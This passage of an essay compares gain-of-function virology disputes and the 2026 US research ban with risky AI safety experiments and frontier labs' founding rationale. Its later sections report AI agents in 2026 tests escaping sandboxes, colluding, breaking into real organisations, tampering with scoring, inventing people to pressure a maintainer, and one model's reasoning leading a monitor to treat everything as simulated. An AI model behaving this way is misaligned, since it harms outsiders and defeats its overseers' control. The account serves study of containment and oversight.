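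The 18 members who voted had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, yet they disagreed about what it described. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they concluded that nobody could misuse the paper in the near term. The minority thought the altered viruses did spread this way and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so they concluded that near-term misuse was possible.

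The majority and minority also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new, unpublished information about the virus in the wild, which suggested that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. It also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to withhold useful findings. The minority doubted that wild viruses would evolve along the same path as laboratory ones. If they didn't, officials who focused on the published mutations might miss more important ones. The minority also pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

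The board reasonably changed its mind after receiving new information, but much of that information came from the researchers whose work it was judging. Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Michael Imperiale, a board member, later told a journalist that he hadn't understood from the original paper that the virus spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu does. Even if the board was right to be alarmed in 2011 and less alarmed in 2012, an outsider who relied on its judgment was also relying on how Fouchier had described his results.

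The board could also do little about the experiments, because the researchers had already finished them. Its members complained about this and said that officials should identify such problems early in the research, not when a paper is ready for publication. In April, NIH accepted the board's recommendation to publish the studies. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was meanwhile using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper.

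### Two estimates about 40 million times apart

In the summer of 2014, after a series of accidents at US government laboratories, two groups of scientists issued opposing statements. The Cambridge Working Group, which the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch formed with colleagues, wanted scientists to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks. It said that accidents with any pathogen were a concern, but that accidents with these new ones "raise grave new concerns" (quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*). Scientists for Science, whose signatories included Kawaoka, answered that researchers could do this work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

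More than 300 people eventually signed the first statement and more than 200 signed the second. One virologist, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, signed both. An outsider can learn little from these numbers, partly because people who doubt a line of research tend not to take it up.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, then tried to quantify the danger. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they strongly supported research on dangerous pathogens in general and thought almost all of it could go ahead with little or no risk of an epidemic. The exception was work intended to create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

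"Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens" (2014) estimated the risk of this research from accident reports that US laboratories filed between 2004 and 2010. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The paper put the chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak at between 5% and 60%, so the chance of a pandemic was roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did this research.

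*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary estimating that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, for an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2,000 comes from multiplying the smaller death toll by the higher probability of a pandemic (2 million × 0.1%). With the lower probability, 0.01%, the expected toll would be 200.

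Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports but concluded that in his own laboratory, where ten people had access, an infection that spread to someone else would happen far less than once every 33 billion years. He didn't estimate expected deaths, so the two results can be compared only on how often such an infection would happen. The table shows how he calculated his figure.

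| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, before adjustments | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | 10 times fewer infections | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | 65% fewer infections | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% fewer infections | 5 times |
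| Chance that an infection spreads, before adjustments | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | None |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | No adjustment | 100 times less | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | 100 times less spread | 100 times |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | No adjustment | 2 times less | 2 times |
| Infection followed by spread, per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

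Part of the gap comes from how each side counted accidents. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier used a rate of less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that seeing no infections doesn't prove the rate is close to zero. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed, which is 3/2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year. That is only slightly lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's original 0.2%.

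They also objected to counting everyone who had permission to enter a laboratory, since some of those people spent little time there. They preferred records from the laboratories of NIH's own infectious-disease institute, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per person for each full-time year of roughly 2,000 hours.

However, most of the gap comes from four round numbers: 10 for containment and training, 100 for reduced shedding, 100 for quarantine and 2 for weaker transmission. Together they lower the estimated risk by a factor of 200,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked, and described his figures as conservative.

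Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that Fouchier's extra precautions deserved some credit, but called the factor of 10 arbitrary. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected person perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100, and only if someone noticed the infection in time and the drugs worked against the altered strain. They also accused him of counting some protection twice. Many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the reported infections were those that these measures had failed to prevent.

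Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards don't all fail together. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, believing it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to quarantine themselves or take antiviral drugs.

If, hypothetically, one infection in ten happened this way, Fouchier's factors for shedding and quarantine would make the other nine 10,000 times less likely to spread but would not affect the tenth. The average chance of spread would be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, so the two safeguards would reduce the risk about tenfold rather than 10,000-fold.

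### What the low estimate does to the benefit

Fouchier also argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in people. He thought they would kill fewer people than his critics assumed, partly because official figures for H5N1 miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted there were many such cases, and replied that if the virus was harmless to people because it had adapted to ferrets, the experiments were a poor guide to human pandemics.

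Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which 25% of the strains from such experiments are dangerous to people and 75% are weak, but nobody knows which are which. The risk from an accident is then about a quarter of their original estimate. But when health officials respond to a wild virus with the same mutations, the strain will be harmless three times out of four. They concluded that Fouchier's point lowers the risk modestly but may eliminate the benefit. They also noted that the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts treat as a warning sign, so watching for that mutation might have drawn attention away from the virus.

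Fouchier had already argued that researchers can learn general principles from animals without assuming that people will respond the same way. That is reasonable for basic research, but it doesn't justify treating particular mutations as warning signs. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* also mentions doubts about how accurately ferret studies predict spread between people.

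Fouchier also argued that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. Even his critics' estimates are consistent with this. But a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident would be in addition to the natural ones, so the experiments are worthwhile only if they reduce the natural danger by more than the danger they add.

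If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, research would break even when it prevented as much pandemic risk as it added. The natural risk is about 3.3% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that a year of work in one laboratory adds a risk of 0.01% to 0.1%, so the work would have to prevent between 0.3% and 3% of one year's natural risk. By Fouchier's estimate of one laboratory pandemic every 33 billion years, preventing about a billionth of that natural risk would be enough. Almost any benefit would meet that threshold, so his conclusion depends heavily on the 33 billion figure. Neither side gave a figure for the benefit.

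Fouchier, who did the experiments, gave the low estimate. He declared funding from the European Union and NIH for this kind of research, and a patent related to influenza viruses. That gives an outsider reason to check his assumptions but doesn't show that they are wrong. He knew his laboratory's airtight cabinets, air filters and alarms, while Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for many laboratories, some of them probably less careful. His laboratory may well have been ten times safer than most. But an outsider could believe everything he said about the equipment and still reject his estimate, because the risk also depends on how people behave when they don't know that something has gone wrong.

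Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that the US government hired to assess the research, later made its own estimate. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the chance of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. This range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. But even its lowest figure is more than 600,000 times as high as Fouchier's highest figure for his one laboratory. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse, which Fouchier's calculation left out, to be about as serious a risk as accidents.

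### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. The pause applied to whole kinds of experiment, so officials could stop a project without first deciding whether its benefits justified its risks. It affected 18 projects, and officials soon exempted seven of them. They had to judge each of those seven individually, but they worked for the government that had been funding the research.

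Gryphon's report was supposed to support a more careful decision. Its title described it as an analysis of both risks and benefits, but Wain-Hobson complains that it mostly discussed biological risks and never weighed them against the claimed benefits. This is partly because the two are hard to measure in the same units. Expected deaths can be calculated from an accident rate and a death toll, but there is no similar way to calculate how many lives a better understanding of a virus will save.

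The framework that replaced the pause in 2017 asked a committee of federal officials to judge a project's benefit, including whether safer experiments could answer the same question. The committee usually saw a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it had first identified it as potentially dangerous. Only a handful of projects reached the committee in the framework's early years. An outsider couldn't tell from that number whether few dangerous projects existed or the agencies interpreted the definition narrowly.

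In 2024 the government combined these reviews with an older system that covered listed pathogens and listed kinds of experiment. Researchers and their institutions were to identify such work, and the funding agency would then check. The policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy, which took more than 14 months.

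The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which include making it spread more easily, infect new species or resist treatment. The ban applies only if the experiment could also cause serious harm to society. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), welcomes the policy and takes it to rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

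The policy judges research by its possible outcome instead of by a list of pathogens, so it can cover a dangerous experiment on an organism nobody thought to list. But someone still has to predict the outcome. The policy treats an experiment as potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect a dangerous result "with a non-trivial likelihood", and not if they think such a result is possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't set a percentage for "non-trivial".

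The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first judgement and must confirm it in writing. A committee at the researcher's institution then helps to assess doubtful projects. It needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and the policy encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it. If an agency is considering funding such a project, a new independent body of officials and specialists reviews it. Each year, this body can also check up to 25% of the cases in which researchers said their work wasn't dangerous. A researcher or an institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years because of false statements.

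These penalties and random checks are an improvement on taking the researcher's word, but the new policy treats benefits inconsistently. It bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, on the grounds that its benefits cannot outweigh its risks. Yet under a footnote to the definition, reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm. The independent body also receives an analysis of risks and benefits for projects in the grey area, although its task there is to make sure the work falls outside the ban. Two reviewers who disagree about the value of an experiment could therefore also disagree about whether it is banned.

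ASM, the main professional society for American microbiologists, says the categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The society represents people whose work the policy may stop, but they are also the most likely to know which useful experiments it would prevent.

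So far, the policy has changed little in practice. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged will stay paused until it issues detailed guidance and the independent review body exists. Counted from the policy's date, 20 July, the deadlines are 18 October 2026 for the government to set up the body and 17 November for it to publish the guidance. As of early October, it is too soon to say how reviewers will use the definition or how many projects they will allow.

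### Mirror life

Scientists have found it easier to agree about mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things consistently use one form for their proteins and the other for their DNA. A mirror organism would reverse this. Nobody has made one, and it would probably take many years, but some scientists had been working towards it because it would be a remarkable achievement and might help explain how life works.

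In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria, built from reversed versions of natural molecules, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might not notice reversed ones. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not stop them either, so the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the group's leading members, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself.

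Her change of mind, like Joseph Rotblat's about the atomic bomb, is strong evidence because it counted against her own work. A single footnote in the 2026 US policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

Several things made agreement easier than it had been with bird flu. No laboratory had a mirror organism to defend or a finished paper to publish, and few careers or budgets depended on making such an organism. The danger would also come from the technology's defining feature, and Sandberg considers that kind of danger the easiest to foresee. Researchers could also give up the organism and keep most of the practical benefits, since they can make individual mirror molecules without making anything alive. Such molecules may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

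Scientists agree less about where research should stop. Some consider the danger too speculative or distant to justify restrictions now, and chemists who make mirror molecules worry that a ban on mirror organisms will spread to their own work. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would be very useful for producing such molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. As with bird flu, people disagree about how to weigh a real benefit against a distant danger.

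### Where AI differs

For years, US policy relied partly on lists of dangerous pathogens. Dangerous AI systems would be harder to list, because a single model can write ordinary software, help a doctor and break into a network. The newer approach of banning certain outcomes might suit AI better, but regulators would then need to predict what an experiment will produce, and AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

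Governments also have less control over funding in AI than in biology. Public agencies pay for much of the research on dangerous viruses, so they can stop a project by refusing a grant. Even in biology this doesn't cover everything, and the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. Refusing grants would stop much less in AI, because private companies pay for most frontier models.

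Laboratories can contain a virus with filters, airtight cabinets and quarantine, although the arguments over Fouchier's estimate show how hard it is to judge how well these work. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy, and some AI experiments involve systems that may act to escape containment. The 2026 policy doesn't ban purely computational biology, even when researchers use it to design new organisms, unless the work involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once researchers plan to make the organism, but software has no equivalent step between designing something dangerous and having it.

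Biologists also had accident reports covering 2,044 laboratory-years. The reports were incomplete, and two careful analyses of them produced very different estimates, but each side could identify the assumptions it rejected. AI companies have begun to disclose serious incidents, but nobody publishes how many risky experiments they run, so outsiders can't calculate even a disputed accident rate.

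## AI safety experiments that create dangers of their own

Virologists tested whether bird flu could spread between mammals by making a virus that did. Some AI safety research resembles that gain-of-function work, because researchers can't study a fault without a system that has it, or measure a dangerous ability without letting a model use it. This added danger is the direct hazard of the work, m in the earlier sum. In the summer of 2026, several laboratories disclosed that their tests had led to attacks on real organisations, so outsiders can now judge m from real cases.

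### Why researchers build what they fear

Some researchers train a model to misbehave on purpose. A company that wants to know whether its monitors would catch a deceptive model needs a deceptive model to test them on, and if it waits for one to appear among its products, it may find out too late. Deliberate training also helps identify what causes misbehavior. If two copies of a model differ in only one part of their training and only one copy misbehaves, that part is probably responsible. But these experiments produce a worse-behaved model than any the company would knowingly release, stored in a file that someone could steal or use by mistake.

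Other researchers test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. They usually switch off the safeguards used in the customer version, because if the model refuses every request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusals. They also set hard tasks and allow plenty of time, since an easy or short test might miss an ability that a determined criminal would find. The test therefore combines a capable model, weak safeguards and an instruction to attack something. The sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the test runs, is almost the only protection left.

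### A model trained to cheat

Models learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks in a training environment and receive a score. Some environments have flaws that let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat this way becomes more willing to do harm elsewhere.

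Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own environments in which a model had already cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that one could. The researchers then placed the model in scenarios based partly on that summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the response to everything it did, so the company network it attacked was not real.

The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

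The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, because the model's size and maker stayed the same. It doesn't show how much cheating a model must learn before this happens, and 80 faulty environments at once is a lot. But ordinary training includes faulty environments too. During a month-long review that spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using, for problems that ranged from cheating to broken tasks. The company also concludes that its clean-up is a major reason its public models behave better. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less directly, because the public models also differ from the trained one in other ways.

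### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

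The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

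Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also blames training that had rewarded cheating and the company's failure to apply its usual monitoring to these tests. According to METR's reconstruction of the attack, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

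OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. METR's inquiry did not cover how OpenAI's staff responded, so the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. That evidence is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

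OpenAI has since locked away the research model that led the attack and begun moving risky tests into stricter isolation. An automatic monitor must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

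OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All six runs involved tests by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

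In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used its credentials to go further into the company's systems. In the last run, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems in tests linked to Irregular.

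Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but partly withdrew this in a later assessment, Anthropic (2026). When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. They also found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

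Anthropic has installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. When outside testers use its unreleased models without the normal cybersecurity safeguards, the company also requires them to check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and state clearly which systems are off limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on human vigilance.

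AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, and no monitor was watching the test as it ran. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that every task has a proper solution.

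| Experiment | Barrier between the model and real systems | Time before the tester noticed | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model trained to cheat | Another model simulated all its tools | Not applicable | None |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | A sandbox that the agents broke out of | 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began | Stolen credentials, code and some private data |
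| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | None, by mistake | About 3 months for the earliest case reported in July, and 7 for the January case | Break-ins at several organisations |
| AISI's test | None, by choice | 3 days | None found |

### Judging the test instead of the tester

All these experiments had a protective purpose, and there is no sign that anyone ran them in bad faith. If asked why they were doing the work, the researchers would all have given much the same answer. Researchers deliberately made only one model in the table worse, and it was the one that could not hurt anybody, because its tools were simulated.

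It is therefore more useful to ask about containment than about motive. The first section described a hypothetical laboratory that trains a model to break into networks and carelessly leaves the test machine online. Anthropic and Irregular did nearly the same thing, although neither knew the connection was open. They could easily have checked whether the machine could reach the internet, and the danger came from the ability they were testing. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one layer of defence.

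Monitoring matters because containment sometimes fails, as it did at OpenAI. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents there. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions live, however, were reliable.

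The amount of harm is a poor guide to how careful a tester was. AISI's agents did less damage than OpenAI's, partly because a stranger checked some code properly. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced that its models had attacked another company during a test. AISI concedes that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Such access had been common practice, though, and AISI stopped the test within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI's decisions look worse to me than its motives or its sandbox, because its staff let one test continue after an alert and restarted others after a break-in.

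Disclosure lets outsiders make these comparisons, but the published numbers are easy to misread. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004%. AISI counted every action outside the rules in a single test with open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins across many different tests. Ranking laboratories by these figures would penalize the one that counted most broadly and give the others a reason to look less hard.

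### Whether the same faults would have appeared in deployment

Defenders of such tests can reply that the faults were already in the models, and that it is better for researchers to find them than for customers to. AISI makes this argument, and says the behaviour it saw is precisely what it exists to uncover. Anthropic learned from the incidents that its pre-release checks had missed misconduct this severe, and has since added tests for it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

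But the companies' own evidence suggests that these attacks would probably not have happened in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software ChatGPT customers get could reduce its agents' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. The model that led the attack was never meant for release. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. A company that says its products were safe from this behaviour can't easily also argue that the damage would have happened later anyway.

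The reply is stronger for other routes to harm. Safeguards can fail, thieves can copy a model without them, and OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon. For those cases, it is useful to know what a model does without safeguards. That justifies running a test, but not with a live connection to other people's computers. A sealed sandbox lowers m in the earlier sum and usually preserves most of the benefit, b.

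Some of the benefit may depend on realism, though. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can be sure that they would do the same on the real internet. A tester who wants to find out may have reason to allow some real access, with a person watching and a short list of permitted sites. The organisations affected in 2026 had no such protection, and nobody had asked for their consent.

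### Publishing what the experiments find

An experiment that harms nobody can still be dangerous if its results help someone do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if they have the resources to look for a remedy, and one exists that can reach everyone at risk cheaply.

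Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes it after the maker has released an update. OpenAI's agents had exploited software made by JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before its full report, and later helped the company test fixes. Once users have installed the update, a description of the flaw is little help in attacking them, and other programmers can learn from it.

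Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people should not assume the same of AI research. Much of the harm from AI would come through people and institutions, which no software update can fix. If a paper explains how to produce convincing fake messages, for example, the defence may require millions of people to become more suspicious. A method of making a model misbehave is similarly hard to counter, because anyone with an openly available model could apply it, and no developer could recall the resulting model.

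The balance of benefit and danger can also differ between parts of one study. The finding that cheating in training can lead to worse misconduct helps every developer who wants to clean up its training environments, and is of little use to a criminal. A complete set of the faulty environments would help other scientists check the finding, but also help anyone who wanted to build a hostile model. Researchers could publish the finding and share the environments only with people they trust, though this would make independent checking harder.

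OpenAI's first announcement is a good example of publication that helped defenders. OpenAI reported that models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Within three days, Anthropic had started a search, stopped its cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents of its own. Anthropic needed only the general facts to do this, not instructions for repeating the attack.

AI models can also read published research, and as readers they don't quite fit Shevlane and Dafoe's categories of attackers and defenders. Some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's paper and code during the test and used them to work out the answers. Scientists publish such material so that others can check their scores, but a model with internet access can use it to defeat the test.

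Laboratories may withhold details for reasons largely unrelated to danger. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, but withheld the rest to protect the organisations its models had attacked. An outsider can reasonably ask a laboratory why it withheld details and whether anyone independent has seen them.

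## The argument for building dangerous systems in order to make them safe

OpenAI and Anthropic made many of the models that attacked real organisations during tests in 2026, yet the founders of both companies say they started them so that powerful AI would turn out well. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because there is a serious argument that people who fear a technology should help to build it. It has four premises:

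1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one group decides.
2. The outcome will be better if careful people build it.
3. Safety researchers need to work with the most capable models.
4. A company at the frontier can influence its rivals and governments.

If all of these are true, a careful group that stays out makes the world more dangerous.

### Laboratories founded on distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded, and Musk feared what would happen if DeepMind won. Others shared his fear. An exhibit from his later lawsuit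 against Altman, in The Tech Emails Files, reads "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". By January 2016, Hassabis had told Musk that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world", according to Internal Tech Emails. He objected to OpenAI's plan to share its work openly, which could help careless people as much as careful ones. OpenAI's founders had considered this and wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) published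 in *OpenAI Announced*. The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's current page.

OpenAI's founders had hoped to lead the field, and by 2018 the company considered this necessary. It wrote in its Charter that year that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company has since published new principles, so the Charter is evidence of what its leaders thought in 2018.

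Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. His account of the founding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) focuses on what a careful company could achieve. Musk started xAI, another frontier developer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after clashes there, according to The Decoder, and founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. Dataconomy (2024) attributes the new company to a falling-out with OpenAI's leaders over safety. Sutskever's own explanation was milder, that he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

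Safe Superintelligence plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It also promises to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, much as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. The newer founders may have been right to distrust the older laboratories, but each laboratory founded out of that distrust added another competitor to the race.

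### AI that someone else would build

People who say that AI will be built "anyway" may mean that it will arrive eventually or that it will arrive just as soon. Altman's email supports only the first claim. If AI would have arrived five years later without OpenAI, he was right that nobody could stop it, but OpenAI still left the world five fewer years to prepare.

The premise that AI is coming regardless also becomes truer as people act on it. Each founder who believes it brings in money and staff, which gives the next founder better reason to believe it too. Amodei can now truthfully say that a sizable number of groups, including his own company, could build powerful AI.

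Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would, his objection is about coordination, and progress on a treaty could change his mind. If he thinks it wouldn't, he favours building AI even if people could stop it, and the claim that AI development is inevitable matters much less to his case.

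Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is reassuring, but it fits awkwardly with the usual argument against laboratories abstaining, which is that it leaves the field to others, because those others would still be there if Anthropic stopped. Amodei could answer that a company with no safe way to build AI has nothing to offer by continuing. But then the argument for taking part depends on his confidence that AI can be made safe, and Mowshowitz complains that he never explains the basis for it.

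### How much the builder's care matters

Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed, but depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests after agents had taken over an internal service, and more careful staff might not have done so.

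Being more careful than a rival may not be enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. They think this matters most for catastrophes people could not recover from, where even one failure is unacceptable. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe and a careful one 10%. The careful company has halved the risk but reached only one nine, far from the "very small" risk that Amodei considers possible.

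The argument also depends on developers staying careful under competition. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement of its views, Andy Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive partly because it never discussed incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist needs a long justification.

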